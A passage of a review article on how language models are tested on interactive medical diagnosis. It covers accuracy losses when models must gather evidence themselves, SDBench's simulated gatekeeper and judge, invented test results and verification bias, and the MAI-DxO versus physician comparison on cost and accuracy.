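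Part of the drop comes from the harder task rather than from a failing of the models. The full record of a published case often contains the biopsy or culture that settled the diagnosis, and even an order for an unusual test is a clue to what the doctors suspected. Physicians would presumably lose accuracy too if they had to start from one sentence. Ravenda and colleagues didn't test physicians, so their study doesn't show how much of a 25-point loss a competent doctor would share.

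### Where the accuracy goes

A model can lose accuracy because it doesn't ask for information, asks for the wrong information, misreads the answers or stops too soon. Several studies help to separate these causes, each of which needs a different remedy.

The main problem in MediQ was that the models asked no questions at all in most cases. Li and colleagues attribute this to training that rewards an answer to every question, even when the information is incomplete. They got better results by making the model rate its own confidence, explain the rating and ask a question whenever the rating was too low. With the best version of this method, Llama 3 70B's accuracy rose from 55.1% to 60.9%, still far below its 84.7% on full cases. In the blood cancer study, several recent models still requested only one or two items before committing to an answer. The share of the available data that a model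 requested was the best single predictor of its accuracy (a correlation of 0.69).

How much accuracy falls depends on which information is missing. In *MedClarify*, Wong, Heesen and colleagues (2026) removed one kind of information at a time from written cases. Accuracy fell by 19.8 points without the laboratory results and by 16.6 without imaging, but by only about 7 without the symptoms or the physical examination. The models tested on MIMIC-CDM often reached a diagnosis without requesting a scan. One of them, OASST, checked pancreatic enzymes in only 56.5% of the patients with pancreatitis, though guidelines call for the test.

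**Asking for the wrong things.** In Hx2Dx, most models made many requests. GPT-6 Luna used nearly all of its 50 turns, and so did Gemma 3 27B, which scored over 20 points lower. The experiment with GLM 5.3 Flash's work-ups suggests that the choice of questions and tests matters more than their number. With these work-ups, the three weakest models recovered about two-thirds of what they had lost, and GPT-6 Luna slightly outscored GLM 5.3 Flash itself, although that difference was not statistically significant.

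Ravenda and colleagues conclude that the models' main weakness is in gathering evidence, and that they could have made the diagnosis if they had asked better questions. The experiment supports this, but it did not fully separate gathering evidence from interpreting it. The other models also received GLM 5.3 Flash's written readings of the scans and other images, which gave the weaker ones help with interpretation.

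Ling (2026) examined individual requests in *From Hindsight to Foresight*. The main experiment used 181 cases that the model DeepSeek V3.2 had already solved from the full record. When the model had to request facts one at a time, it was right in 33.1% of cases after three requests. Ling then showed it the complete record without the diagnosis and had it pick the most useful facts. Given the first three of those facts, it was right in 73.5% of cases.

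Part of this 40-point difference comes from wasted requests. About a quarter of them repeated something the model already had, and another 16% matched nothing in the record, so three requests yielded only about two new facts. But when Ling gave the model equally few of the facts it had picked in hindsight, it still scored 63.0%. Roughly 30 of the 40 points therefore depend on which facts the model obtained, and only about 10 on how many. In a subset of 120 cases, accuracy after three requests was 31.7% with or without a menu of available items, much like the list that Gorry's program had. Having to think of what to ask is therefore unlikely to be the main obstacle.

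Hindsight is an unfair standard, as Ling acknowledges. A model that has seen the results can pick the one scan that turned out to be abnormal, but a doctor has to order it without knowing what it will show. A better test is to give a model one more fact after it has reached a wrong diagnosis. In a small group of 33 cases, adding the most useful fact the model had missed corrected the diagnosis 39 percentage points more often than adding another fact from the same case. This means that missing evidence directly caused many of the errors.

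**Misreading the answers.** Johri and colleagues tested how much this problem lowers accuracy by rewriting each finished conversation as a single paragraph. The paragraph added no new information, yet GPT-4's multiple-choice score rose from 62.7% to 66.9%. So about a fifth of its 19-point loss came from having to piece together facts from a conversation. Without answer choices, the rewriting made no significant difference for GPT-4. Li and colleagues found a similar effect in GPT-3.5, which gained 5.7 points when they removed repeated questions and turned the dialogue into a paragraph.

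Some older models also often misinterpreted test results. Hager and colleagues gave them laboratory values with the normal range and asked whether each value was low, normal or high. Llama 2 Chat recognized only about a quarter of the low values and half of the high ones.

Asking good questions doesn't guarantee a good conclusion. In *Do LLMs Know What to Ask and When?*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found that models whose questions were about equally informative had quite different final accuracy, although they tested the models on a game of twenty questions rather than on medical cases. This makes the Hx2Dx result harder to interpret. Even with GLM 5.3 Flash's work-ups, every model scored well below its full-case accuracy. Ravenda and colleagues attribute the gap to evidence that GLM 5.3 Flash never obtained, but the models may also read a long transcript less well than an orderly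 record. Rewriting the transcripts first, as Johri and colleagues did with theirs, could have separated these two explanations.

**Stopping early.** Dermatologists who reviewed a sample of GPT-4's conversations in CRAFT-MD found that only 53% contained enough information to make a single diagnosis most likely. In the others, GPT-4 had stopped too soon by that standard. Hager and colleagues also called their models hasty. In Hx2Dx, however, encounters that ended in a wrong diagnosis were no shorter than successful ones, and for most models they were slightly longer. Ling found that extra requests helped, but slowly. DeepSeek V3.2's score rose from 33.1% after three requests to 52.5% after twelve. Newer models seem to lose less from stopping early than from choosing poor questions, though stopping early is clearly still a problem for those that stop after one or two requests.

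Several of these weaknesses may come from training, because most medical training material presents complete cases. Google tried to correct this with AMIE, which it trained partly on simulated consultations (Tu, Schaekermann and colleagues, 2025, *Towards conversational diagnostic artificial intelligence*). AMIE played both doctor and patient, while another copy criticized the doctor's performance.

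### The case for keeping static tests

Evaluators still need written cases to measure the drop. Without a full-case score, they couldn't tell whether a model lacked the knowledge or failed to obtain the findings. Judging by its two scores in Hx2Dx, GPT-6 Luna mainly needs to improve its work-ups. Llama 4 Scout scored 57.9% even with the full case, so it also needs to get better at diagnosis.

Static tests also take less time and labor, because a written case needs no conversation. Even with simulated patients, Johri and colleagues needed two to three days of computing and about 15 hours of expert review for 10,000 conversations, and they estimated that human patients and graders would have needed more than 1,100 hours. Written cases also avoid the errors of a simulated patient, which can make a good model look bad, and they make comparison with people easier. Brodeur and colleagues could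 compare o1-preview with hundreds of physicians because earlier studies had already given the physicians the same cases.

How much weight to give a static score depends on what the system is for. A full or staged case is close to the real task if the system will offer a second opinion on a record that doctors have already compiled. But a static score can mislead badly if the system will interview patients before a doctor sees them. As Ravenda and colleagues point out, the model's questions determine what evidence will be available, and a doctor who reads the transcript later may not notice that a question is missing.

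## How a simulated patient answers, and how the diagnosis is marked

When a model runs its own work-up, the evaluation needs a way to answer its questions, supply its test results and judge whether its final diagnosis is right. Many evaluations use other language models for all of this. Those models' mistakes, and gaps in the hospital records they work from, then affect the score.

### One case from start to finish

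King and Nori (2025) announced the first SDBench results in *The Path to Medical Superintelligence* in June 2025, and *Science* published the study in October 2026. Each SDBench case opens with a few sentences about the patient. One describes a 52-year-old man in a hospital in Argentina with a fever, dangerously low oxygen, cloudy areas on his lung images and an unusually high proportion of red cells in his blood.

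The diagnostician, which can be a program or a physician, then asks questions, orders tests or ends the case by giving a final diagnosis. Each order must name a specific test, such as "complete blood count" rather than "blood work".

The replies come from the *gatekeeper*, the program that holds the case file and reveals a finding only when the diagnostician asks for it. In the preprint, Nori and colleagues used OpenAI's o4-mini for this role and gave it the full published case, including the final diagnosis. Under rules devised by physicians, it withholds scans until the diagnostician orders them, refuses vague requests, and doesn't interpret results or comment on a suspected disease. If a finding alone would establish the diagnosis, the gatekeeper reveals it only when the diagnostician orders the exact test that would show it.

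Once the diagnostician gives its final diagnosis, the *judge* (OpenAI's o3 in the preprint) compares it with the hospital's. A separate program estimates what the tests would have cost.

The gatekeeper replies in clinical language rather than playing a patient, and Nori and colleagues compare questioning it to looking through a medical record. Forgotten symptoms and misunderstood questions never affect its answers.

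### Where the cases come from

The first of SDBench's two case sets contains 304 consecutive case conferences from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, published between 2017 and 2025, in which doctors at Massachusetts General Hospital work through a real patient's illness for teaching. Most of the cases are hard, though a few have diagnoses as common as Covid-19 pneumonia. The version in *Science* adds a second set of 325 emergency admissions from MIMIC-IV-ED, a database of anonymized records from a Boston hospital. EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) describes these as more typical emergency cases.

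For the preprint, Nori and colleagues used 248 journal cases during development and set aside the 56 most recent, running nothing on them until they had settled their methods. Holding cases back guards against tuning the system to particular patients. Most of the 56 cases also appeared after the tested models' training data ended, which guards against memorization. This second safeguard weakens over time, because newer models' training data may include those cases.

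Nori, Daswani and colleagues now divide the benchmark's cases into training, validation and test sets, according to its project page, *SDBench*. Developers can use the training set as they like, and published results cover the validation and test sets combined. A published score can therefore include cases that developers consulted while building the system, although MAI-DxO did about as well on the 56 hidden cases as on the rest.

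The code and the prompts for the gatekeeper and the judge are free to download, but access to both sets of cases is restricted. The emergency set requires training, approved credentials and a data use agreement. The journal set, which researchers need to check the best-known scores, requires a license from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. Only five invented cases come with the code, and Nori and colleagues advise against reporting performance on them.

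### The tests nobody ordered

A case file contains only the results of tests that the patient's doctors ordered. A diagnostician who suspects a different disease will soon ask for a result that the file doesn't have. In SDBench's pilot studies, this happened with a significant fraction of requests from both physicians and models.

When the diagnostician requests a test that the original doctors didn't order, the simplest reply is "not available". This is truthful, but it reveals what those doctors were thinking, which a doctor seeing a new patient wouldn't know. Suppose doctors order a test for 80% of the patients who turn out to have a disease and for 20% of those who don't. At a pretest probability of 30%, learning that nobody ordered the test lowers the probability of disease to about 10%. Learning that a result exists raises it to about 63%, even before the diagnostician reads the result.

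Nori and colleagues first used this reply but abandoned it after finding that it signaled which requests departed from the original case and discouraged reasonable alternatives. *Towards Autonomous Medical Artificial Intelligence Agents* describes AIDOC, a system that takes histories, orders tests and plans treatment inside a simulated records system. In the version first sent to referees, AIDOC received "N/A" whenever it requested a test that the hospital had not done. One referee considered this unrealistic and proposed that a clinician stand in for the records system and supply the missing results. That would probably produce better replies, but the clinician would still be guessing the results.

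Another remedy is to offer only the tests that are in the file. The diagnostician then never orders a test that has no result, but the list of tests reveals even more than a reply of "not available" does. If the list includes a vitamin C level, for instance, someone must have suspected scurvy.

Some evaluators let a model choose any test but give credit only for tests in the patient's record. In *Evolving Interactive Diagnostic Agents in a Virtual Clinical Environment*, Qiu, Wu and colleagues (2025) showed models a real record up to a certain point, asked for the next test, and gave credit only if that test appeared later in the record. This method counted useful tests that the hospital had overlooked as mistakes and pointless tests that it had ordered as successes.

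This kind of marking favors systems that have learned the hospital's habits. Qiu and colleagues' own system, DiagAgent, got credit for 68.5% of its choices on the hospital database that had supplied its training data, 44 percentage points more than its nearest competitor. On cases from three other sources, it scored 65.3% and GPT-4o scored 52.1%. The much smaller lead suggests that part of DiagAgent's advantage came from familiarity with one hospital, although Qiu and colleagues also compiled the lists of tests that earned credit differently for the other sources.

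### Inventing a result

When the case file has no result for a requested test, SDBench's gatekeeper now makes one up. The result has to fit the rest of the case and be what the test would probably have shown, and the diagnostician is not told that it is synthetic. This lets the diagnostician pursue any line of testing, but an invented result can also mislead it or help it too much.

凤凰网's *顶刊给“AI医生”正名* (2026), a Chinese news report, retells a case from the *Science* paper. The patient had fallen repeatedly over several months and had weak legs, easy bruising, bleeding gums and missing teeth. GPT-5 on its own focused on nerve disorders and ended with an explanation that combined several factors. MAI-DxO found that the patient had once had a gastric bypass and rarely ate fruit, and it ordered a vitamin C level, which confirmed scurvy.

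Suppose another diagnostician orders a copper level, which the file doesn't contain. The order is sensible because a gastric bypass can also cause copper deficiency, which damages nerves and makes walking difficult. The gatekeeper's file attributes everything to scurvy, so the gatekeeper will probably return a normal level. The diagnostician can then rule out copper deficiency and is closer to the right answer. But a real patient who ate poorly and absorbed nutrients badly could well have been short of copper too, and a doctor who found that might have stopped looking before finding the scurvy. In that case, the invented result would have made the order more helpful than it should have been.

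An invented normal result can also mislead a diagnostician that orders a good test. Suppose the diagnostician suspects scurvy and orders a skin biopsy, which in scurvy often shows bleeding around the hair follicles. If the file mentions no biopsy and the gatekeeper reports normal skin, the diagnostician has a reason to drop the correct diagnosis.

The hand sanitizer case shows that a result can be consistent with the diagnosis and still be wrong. If the hospital had not measured the blood's acidity, a gatekeeper with access to the diagnosis would presumably have returned the normal value expected from textbooks instead of the patient's real, abnormal one.

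A gatekeeper that always returns the most likely result also eliminates false alarms. Laboratories usually set the normal range of a blood test so that about 5% of healthy people fall outside it. If a healthy person has 20 independent tests, the chance of at least one abnormal result is about 64%. In a simulation, a diagnostician that orders 20 irrelevant tests may get 20 normal results. The simulation charges for those tests but leaves out the follow-up tests that false alarms would have led to in a real hospital.

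### Training a model to generate results

Qiu and colleagues built a simulator, DiagGym, that could reduce this problem. It is a language model trained on hospital records to predict a test result from the patient's history, earlier results and final diagnosis. Because it learned from real results, it can also reproduce some of their untidiness.

In a test on 863 cases, each with a different disease, DiagGym scored 4.65 on a measure of how much numerical results vary between patients. The real records scored 5.31. Of the general-purpose models given the same task, Qwen2.5-72B scored only 1.21, as one would expect if it mostly returned typical values. DeepSeek-V3 scored 24.56, so its results varied far too much. These estimates are imprecise, especially DeepSeek-V3's, but they suggest that a gatekeeper without special training can give results that vary too little or too much.

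Three physicians also reviewed 100 of the simulated cases. By majority vote, they found DiagGym's results medically coherent in 95% of cases, compared with 74% for MedGemma, the next best model, and 54% for DeepSeek-V3.

Neither comparison covers the results that matter most, which are those for tests that nobody ordered. The simulator is meant to supply these results, but Qiu and colleagues could measure accuracy only for tests that patients had had. Doctors order a test mainly for patients they think need it, so a model that has learned from those patients may produce too many abnormal results for everyone else. Giving DiagGym the final diagnosis should reduce this error but can't remove it entirely, because a doctor's decision also depends on things that never reach the record, such as how ill the patient looks.

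Invented results still seem the best of these options when the diagnostician is free to choose any test, because both "not available" and a restricted menu reveal the original doctors' reasoning. But evaluators should record which results were invented. They could also run each case several times with different plausible values for the missing tests. If a system's diagnosis changes from run to run, its score partly reflects the values the gatekeeper invented.

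### Who was tested, and the reference diagnosis

Missing tests also affect the diagnosis that evaluators treat as correct. Studies of diagnostic tests have a closely related problem called *verification bias*, which arises when doctors check some patients for a disease more thoroughly than others.

Suppose that 100 of 1,000 patients have a cancer, and that a scan for it has a sensitivity of 70% and a specificity of 90%. The scan is positive in 70 patients with cancer and 90 without. Doctors biopsy all 160 patients with a positive scan, but only one in ten of the 840 with a negative scan. Those biopsies find 3 of the 30 cancers that the scan missed. The hospital now has 73 confirmed cancers, and the scan was positive in 70 of them, so its sensitivity appears to be 96%. The other 27 cancers are missing from the calculation because those patients had no biopsy.

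Something similar can happen when a hospital's diagnosis serves as the answer key. If the doctors in the scurvy case had never measured vitamin C, they might have settled for a combination of causes, much as GPT-5 did. The judge would then have marked GPT-5 right and MAI-DxO wrong. When the original doctors have missed something, this scoring favors systems that also miss it over systems that find it.

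This problem affects the journal's cases less because the doctors usually pursued the diagnosis until they had firm evidence. However, journals rarely publish cases that nobody solved, so the set contains only solved ones. Routine records are more vulnerable. PhysioNet, which distributes the MIMIC-CDM abdominal cases, describes each as containing the information needed to reach the physician's diagnosis, but a case may lack the information needed to show that the physician was wrong.

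AIDOC's cases also came from the MIMIC records. One of its referees pointed out that a discharge diagnosis can depend on information that nobody had in the emergency department. Another noted that the researchers had excluded patients with ambiguous diagnoses, and that everyone in the data had been ill enough to be admitted. Everyone in SDBench's emergency set had also been admitted.

The first of these referees proposed asking independent emergency physicians to agree on diagnoses for a sample of patients, using only the initial findings. This would give a fairer standard for early decisions, but the physicians could still miss the same things the hospital's doctors miss. A more informative check would be to follow patients for months, or to give all of them the decisive test whether or not their doctors suspected the disease. Gorry's nine heart cases, whose diagnoses were confirmed by follow-up,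 met a stronger standard than most large sets of records can.

### How the judge marks an answer

Doctors can describe the same illness in different words, so the judge has to compare meanings. In SDBench, the judge has the whole case file and scores the diagnosis on a five-point scale that physicians wrote. The score depends mainly on whether the patient's care would change if they were treated for the proposed diagnosis instead of the correct one.

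| Score | Relation to the reference diagnosis | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | The same diagnosis, or a more specific version of it | Correct |
| 4 | The right disease, but with a secondary detail missing or slightly wrong; care would stay largely the same | Correct |
| 3 | The right general category with a major error, or the right diagnosis plus an unrelated one | Incorrect |
| 2 | Only a superficial resemblance; would send the work-up in the wrong direction | Incorrect |
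| 1 | No meaningful overlap; would probably lead to harmful care | Incorrect |

The rule about unrelated diagnoses stops a system from raising its score by listing every possible diagnosis. But it could also penalize a system that correctly finds a second illness if the published case doesn't mention it. Since scores of 1, 2 and 3 all count as incorrect, accuracy doesn't distinguish a dangerous answer from a nearly correct one.

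Nori and colleagues had in-house physicians mark 112 diagnoses independently: 56 from their most accurate system and 56 from physicians who had attempted the same cases. They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. Kappa was 0.70 for the system's diagnoses and 0.87 for the physicians'. The lower figure looks worse than it is because, when nearly all answers are right, two markers will agree most of the time even if they mark at random in those proportions. If both accept 90% of the answers, for example, chance agreement is 82%, and three disagreements in 56 are enough to bring kappa down to 0.70. The judge and the physicians disagreed on five of the 112 diagnoses, and in four of those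 the physicians thought the judge had been too strict.

This is good evidence that the judge did not inflate the scores in the preprint. It is weaker evidence about how the judge scores other systems, because all 56 AI diagnoses came from one system, which ran on o3, the same model as the judge. One of AIDOC's referees warned that a language model may prefer answers in its own style, and suggested a second judge from another company. The 56 diagnoses can't rule out such a preference in o3, which could distort comparisons between OpenAI's models and their competitors.

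### What the checks on the gatekeeper leave untested

A panel of physicians also reviewed 508 of the gatekeeper's replies, some real and some synthetic, for hints at the diagnosis, unrequested test results, interpretations, and decisive findings revealed too early. They flagged eight replies as potentially problematic but, after discussion, concluded that none had given away the diagnosis.

That rate is low per reply, but the physicians who attempted SDBench made about 14 requests per case. If 1.6% of replies are problematic and they are spread evenly, about one case in five contains at least one problematic reply. Finding no leaks in 508 replies still leaves room for a true leak rate that could plausibly be as high as 0.6%, which would mean a leak in about 8% of cases of that length.

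A more serious limitation is that the physicians were looking for replies that revealed too much. They could not check whether an invented copper level matched the patient's real one, because nobody knows what it was. Hints can also build up over a work-up without any one reply looking suspicious. Since the gatekeeper has the diagnosis, its synthetic results could consistently favor the correct disease by a small amount.

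Hiding the diagnosis from the gatekeeper would cause a different problem. If a patient had scurvy and the file contained no vitamin C level, a gatekeeper without the diagnosis might well generate a normal one. Qiu and colleagues gave DiagGym the final diagnosis too.

Evaluators could instead measure the effect by giving a second group of physicians only the opening sentences and the synthetic results from each case, and asking for a diagnosis. If these physicians did better than others who had seen only the opening sentences, the synthetic results would contain information about the answer. Some of that information is legitimate, since real test results also point toward the disease. The fairest comparison would therefore be with real results that evaluators had deliberately removed from the file, which would also show how often the gatekeeper's guesses are right.

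### Images, examinations and real people

SDBench supplies every finding as text, so a diagnostician who orders a scan receives a description in which someone has already identified the abnormality. Physical examination findings also come as text. A program only has to request them, whereas a doctor has to press on the abdomen in the right place and recognize what the resistance means. One of AIDOC's referees objected to calling such a request an examination, since the system only retrieves a finding from the record. Hx2Dx supplies the original scans and biopsy images, but no simulation of this kind tests whether a system could physically examine a patient.

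The records also lack answers to many of the questions asked in taking a history. A written history reflects what the doctor asked and thought worth noting, so a gatekeeper has to make up answers as well as laboratory values. AIDOC's simulated patient could only repeat the documented history. The same referee argued that this turned history-taking into information extraction, and recommended using actors instead.

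How much this matters depends on whether scores from simulated patients predict scores with real people. Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) tested this directly in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*. They recruited 1,298 adults in the UK and gave each up to two of ten everyday medical scenarios, such as a sudden severe headache. Participants had to decide what kind of care they needed, from staying at home to calling an ambulance, and name the conditions they had considered. Some talked to a chatbot based on GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, and a control group used whatever they would normally use at home, mostly a search engine or a trusted website.

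When Bean and colleagues gave the chatbots the complete scenarios, the chatbots named at least one relevant condition in 94.9% of cases and chose the right level of care in 56.3%. Participants who used the same chatbots named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases and chose the right level of care in fewer than 44.2%. These participants were no better than the control group at choosing the level of care and worse at naming conditions.

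The transcripts show two points at which participants could miss a relevant condition. First, the chatbots mentioned one in only 66% to 73% of cases. In a sample of 30 conversations, 16 began with a message that left out important information, and the participant added more later in only seven of these. Second, participants did not always pick out the right suggestion when a chatbot made one. The chatbots mentioned an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, and only about a third of those were correct.

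Only the first loss clearly applies to a system like MAI-DxO, which gives the diagnosis itself. That loss is still large, and SDBench can't detect it because its gatekeeper answers fully and in medical terms.

Bean and colleagues then replaced the participants with simulated ones. GPT-4o played a patient who had no medical knowledge and used everyday language, which makes it a more lifelike patient than SDBench's gatekeeper. The simulated participants named a relevant condition in 60.7% of cases and chose the right level of care in 57.3%, both better than the real participants' results. But they behaved too much alike. In 26 of the 30 combinations of chatbot and scenario, either all ten simulated participants chose the right level of care or none did.

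The simulations were also poor at predicting which scenarios real participants would do badly on. With GPT-4o, when simulated participants scored 10 points higher for level of care on one scenario than on another, real participants scored only about 3 points higher. For naming conditions, simulated and real scores were unrelated for all three chatbots. These estimates are rough because each chatbot had only ten scenarios, but a simulation that predicted real results well should have done better.

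The study has limits. Participants acted out a written scenario rather than describing their own symptoms, and people who are really ill might be more forthcoming or more confused. Bean and colleagues collected the data in 2024, and newer models may ask better questions. The scenarios also involved common complaints and no test results. A laboratory reports results the same way however well the patient explains things, so the findings cast most doubt on the part of a simulated work-up that depends on conversation.

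A direct check on SDBench would be to let the same system question real patients. According to EconoTimes, Microsoft plans to study this at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston, where patients will talk to MAI-DxO and physicians will assess them independently. As of October 2026, the company had not given a start date.

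## AI systems and physicians on the same cases

Nori and colleagues have tested AI systems and physicians on SDBench twice, for the 2025 preprint and the 2026 *Science* paper. Both times, the best AI system solved most of the cases and the physicians solved a minority. Fox News' *Microsoft AI beats doctors in simulated diagnosis test* (2026) reports the latest scores as 83% for the AI and 36% for the physicians, but notes that this was a simulation and that the doctors weren't specialists working together. How much the AI's lead means depends on those conditions and on how much testing it could order.

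### One model in five roles

MAI-DxO, the system with the best scores, is an *orchestrator*, a program that organizes how a language model tackles a problem. Most of the medical knowledge comes from the model, and users can replace it with another company's. MAI-DxO makes a single model play five doctors:

- Dr. Hypothesis keeps a ranked list of the three likeliest diagnoses and updates their probabilities after each finding.
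- Dr. Test-Chooser picks up to three tests per round that best distinguish between those diagnoses.
- Dr. Challenger argues against the leading diagnosis, points out findings that don't fit it, and proposes tests that could disprove it.
- Dr. Stewardship suggests cheaper tests that would give the same information and vetoes expensive ones that would add little.
- Dr. Checklist makes sure that the test names are valid and that the panel's reasoning is consistent.

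After a debate, the panel asks questions, orders tests or gives its diagnosis. It can give a diagnosis only when its certainty exceeds a set threshold. An optional budget tracker estimates the cost of the work-up so far and of each proposed test, and the panel can cancel a test after seeing its price.

The preprint includes the transcript of a work-up for a 63-year-old woman with breathlessness and swelling. After 15 questions, the panel's leading diagnosis was IgG4-related disease, an immune disorder that thickens and scars organs. Its second was Erdheim-Chester disease, a rare disorder in which white blood cells build up in the tissues. Dr. Challenger noted that bone involvement would favor Erdheim-Chester disease, but the panel began with a blood test for IgG4 because it was quicker and cheaper. The level was normal, so Erdheim-Chester disease moved to the top of the list, and the panel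 ordered a biopsy and X-rays of the leg bones.

The testing sequence was sensible, with a cheap test first and an invasive one only after the result. But the gatekeeper had made up the normal IgG4 level. The printed transcript labels it as synthetic, but the panel did not have that label when it changed its leading diagnosis.

### Scores and costs

The table gives the main results on the journal cases. In the 2025 rows, the AI systems' scores cover all 304 cases, and the physicians' score covers the 56 most recent. The 2026 figures come from EconoTimes and DoNews, a Chinese news site.

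| Year | Diagnostician | Correct | Estimated cost per case |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | GPT-4o, brief instructions | 49.3% | $2,745 |
| 2025 | o3, brief instructions | 78.6% | $7,850 |
| 2025 | MAI-DxO with o3, on a budget | 79.9% | $2,396 |
| 2025 | MAI-DxO with o3, no budget | 81.9% | $4,735 |
| 2025 | MAI-DxO with o3, several panels | 85.5% | $7,184 |
| 2025 | Physicians without references | 19.9% | $2,963 |
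| 2026 | GPT-5 on its own | 78.9% | $8,409 |
| 2026 | MAI-DxO with GPT-5, on a budget | 80.9% | $2,241 |
| 2026 | MAI-DxO with GPT-5 | 83.2% | $5,430 |
| 2026 | Physicians without references | 22% | – |
| 2026 | Physicians with references | 36% | $4,725 |

In the "several panels" version, independent panels work up the same case and another panel chooses among their diagnoses. Its cost covers every test that any panel ordered, counting duplicates once.

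In their preprint, Nori and colleagues plot accuracy against cost to find the *cost–accuracy frontier*, the set of systems that no other system beats on both. MAI-DxO was more accurate than the physicians and every plain model at every level of spending. The physicians were well behind the frontier. Even the most accurate physician, who got 41% of cases right, was less accurate than GPT-4o and spent more.

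Plain models that spent more also tended to be right more often. Those that did little testing scored between 30% and 50%, and those that scored 70% or more spent at least $4,000 per case. Nori and colleagues call the weaker models' savings a false economy. These models considered too few diseases, so they never ordered the tests that would have settled the diagnosis.

GPT-5 on its own scored almost the same in 2026 as o3 had in 2025. The physicians without references didn't do much better in the second round either, so harder cases are an unlikely explanation. Perhaps the unsolved cases involve problems that a stronger model can't easily fix, such as a misleading invented result or strict marking by the judge, but two models are too few to tell.

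The gap was smaller on the second set of cases, which came from 325 emergency patients. MAI-DxO diagnosed about 80% of them correctly, and the physicians about 47%.

Some accounts of the results combine the accuracy of one version with the cost of another. In the 2025 announcement, King and Nori wrote that MAI-DxO solved up to 85% of the cases and reached the right diagnosis more cost-effectively than physicians. The version that scored 85.5% cost more than twice as much per case as the physicians did. The claim is defensible if "cost-effectively" refers to the cost per correct diagnosis, which was about $8,400 for that version and $14,900 for the physicians. Lapid (2026) reports in the Reuters article *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose ‘sequentially’ like a doctor* that work-ups cost less when the orchestrator designs them than when doctors do. That is true of the budget version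 with GPT-5, which cost less than half as much as the physicians with references, but the version behind the headline figure of 83% cost 15% more than those physicians.

The budget version is the better one to quote because it beat the physicians on both measures and was only about two points less accurate than the other version.

### What the orchestrator adds

Yesil (2026), a physician who works on medical AI, argues in *Microsoft Diagnostic AI Beats Generalists On Hard Cases* that most of the lead over physicians comes from the underlying model. The figures support this criticism. GPT-5 alone was about 43 percentage points ahead of the physicians with references, and MAI-DxO added four more. Yesil also describes the cases as static, which is incorrect because the diagnostician has to request every finding.

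With o3, the orchestrator without a budget solved about ten more of the 304 cases than the plain model, a difference that could be due to chance. The version with several panels solved about 21 more, a statistically significant gain. Weaker models benefited more. Across models from several companies, MAI-DxO raised accuracy by an average of 11 percentage points, although its developers had tuned it mainly on GPT-4.1. Nori and colleagues suggest that an explicit list of diagnoses and a routine for choosing tests give weaker models a structure that stronger ones need less.

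The orchestrator had a larger effect on spending. Even without a budget, it cut the cost of a work-up by about 40% with o3 and 35% with GPT-5. When Nori and colleagues read cases on which MAI-DxO and plain o3 disagreed, they found that o3 often seemed to stick with its first diagnosis and ordered tests that were reasonable for that diagnosis but not very informative. MAI-DxO more often looked for evidence against its leading diagnosis and tried to get information by asking questions before paying for tests. This explanation is plausible, but it rests on the developers' own reading of selected transcripts.

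A simpler explanation for part of the saving is that the plain models' instructions didn't mention cost. Those models were instructed to "ask for enough questions and tests to reach a diagnosis", while MAI-DxO had a role devoted to saving money and a limit of three tests per round. A model given no reason to economize will probably order freely, so the figure of $7,850 per case applies to o3 with those particular instructions. Adding one sentence about cost might have reduced it considerably. The preprint reports no run with such a sentence, and none in which the panel lost one of its five roles, so it can't show whether Dr. Challenger, Dr. Stewardship or the general request for care had the most effect.

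For the main results, the AI systems could ask several questions or order several tests per turn, because physicians who reviewed the set-up thought this more realistic. Grouping tests spares the patient repeated blood draws and long waits. On the 56 most recent cases, Nori and colleagues also ran MAI-DxO with only one question or test per turn. Accuracy stayed at 83.9%, while the average cost fell from $5,084 to $3,991. The theory of sequential testing predicts such a saving, since each result can make the next test unnecessary.

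An SDBench score therefore describes a model together with its instructions and the rules for using it. Testing whether a new orchestrator is better requires keeping everything else the same. *GraphDx* (2026) does this when it compares direct prompting, MAI-DxO and its own rival method on DeepSeek-V3, Kimi-K2 and Llama 3.3, with the same simulated patient, test-result generator and judge throughout. It uses a different simulator, ClinicSim, so the comparison can test MAI-DxO's panel approach but can't check the SDBench scores. Developers also have more reason to tune their own system than a competitor's.

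The evidence would be stronger if an outside group reran MAI-DxO on the original cases. A group with access to the cases can use the code on the SDBench project page to test a newer model, but the page has no table of scores. GPT-5 came out in 2025, so the published scores may well be lower than current models would achieve.

### How the physicians were tested

The 21 physicians in the preprint practiced in the United States or the United Kingdom and had a median of 12 years' experience. Seventeen worked in primary care and four were hospital generalists. They typed their questions and test orders into a chat window and received answers from the same gatekeeper as the AI systems. They had no time limit, but Nori and colleagues asked them to complete as many cases as possible. On average, each completed 36 cases at 11.8 minutes per case, about seven hours of work, without learning which diagnoses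 were right.

These conditions probably lowered their scores, though it's hard to say by how much. A doctor with a puzzling patient can think about the case overnight, look up a rare disease or call a colleague. Doctors also type more slowly than a model generates text, which gives a doctor working through dozens of cases some reason to stop early. On the other hand, the physicians got their findings from a gatekeeper that never left out a symptom by mistake, and they had no other patients waiting.

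The preprint's ban on references was reasonable because the published cases are online, and a search could have led straight to the answer or to an AI-generated summary of it. But the ban also took away tools that doctors use every day. When the *Science* study allowed textbooks and online references, physicians scored 36%, against 22% without them. MAI-DxO's score was nearly four times the physicians' score without references and a little over twice their score with them.

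Part of that 14-point gain could have come from physicians recognizing or finding a published case, which would make 36% too high. The 36% figure could also underestimate what doctors achieve in practice, because these physicians still worked alone. Neither possibility would come close to eliminating the 47-point gap.

The preprint compares AI scores on 304 cases with physicians' scores on 56 of them. This mismatch is a smaller problem than it looks, because the AI systems tended to do better on the 56. MAI-DxO without a budget scored 81.9% on all the cases and 83.9% in the run on the 56, so the gap between it and the physicians is slightly wider on the same cases. With only 56 cases, its true score could still plausibly be anywhere from about 72% to 91%.

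The physicians also worked one request at a time. If MAI-DxO works the same way on the same 56 cases, it diagnoses 83.9% of them correctly at $3,991 per case, compared with 19.9% at $2,963 for the physicians. The physicians spent about a quarter less, but anyone who thinks a correct diagnosis in a serious illness is worth a few thousand dollars would still choose the AI system's results.

### Generalists, specialists and teams

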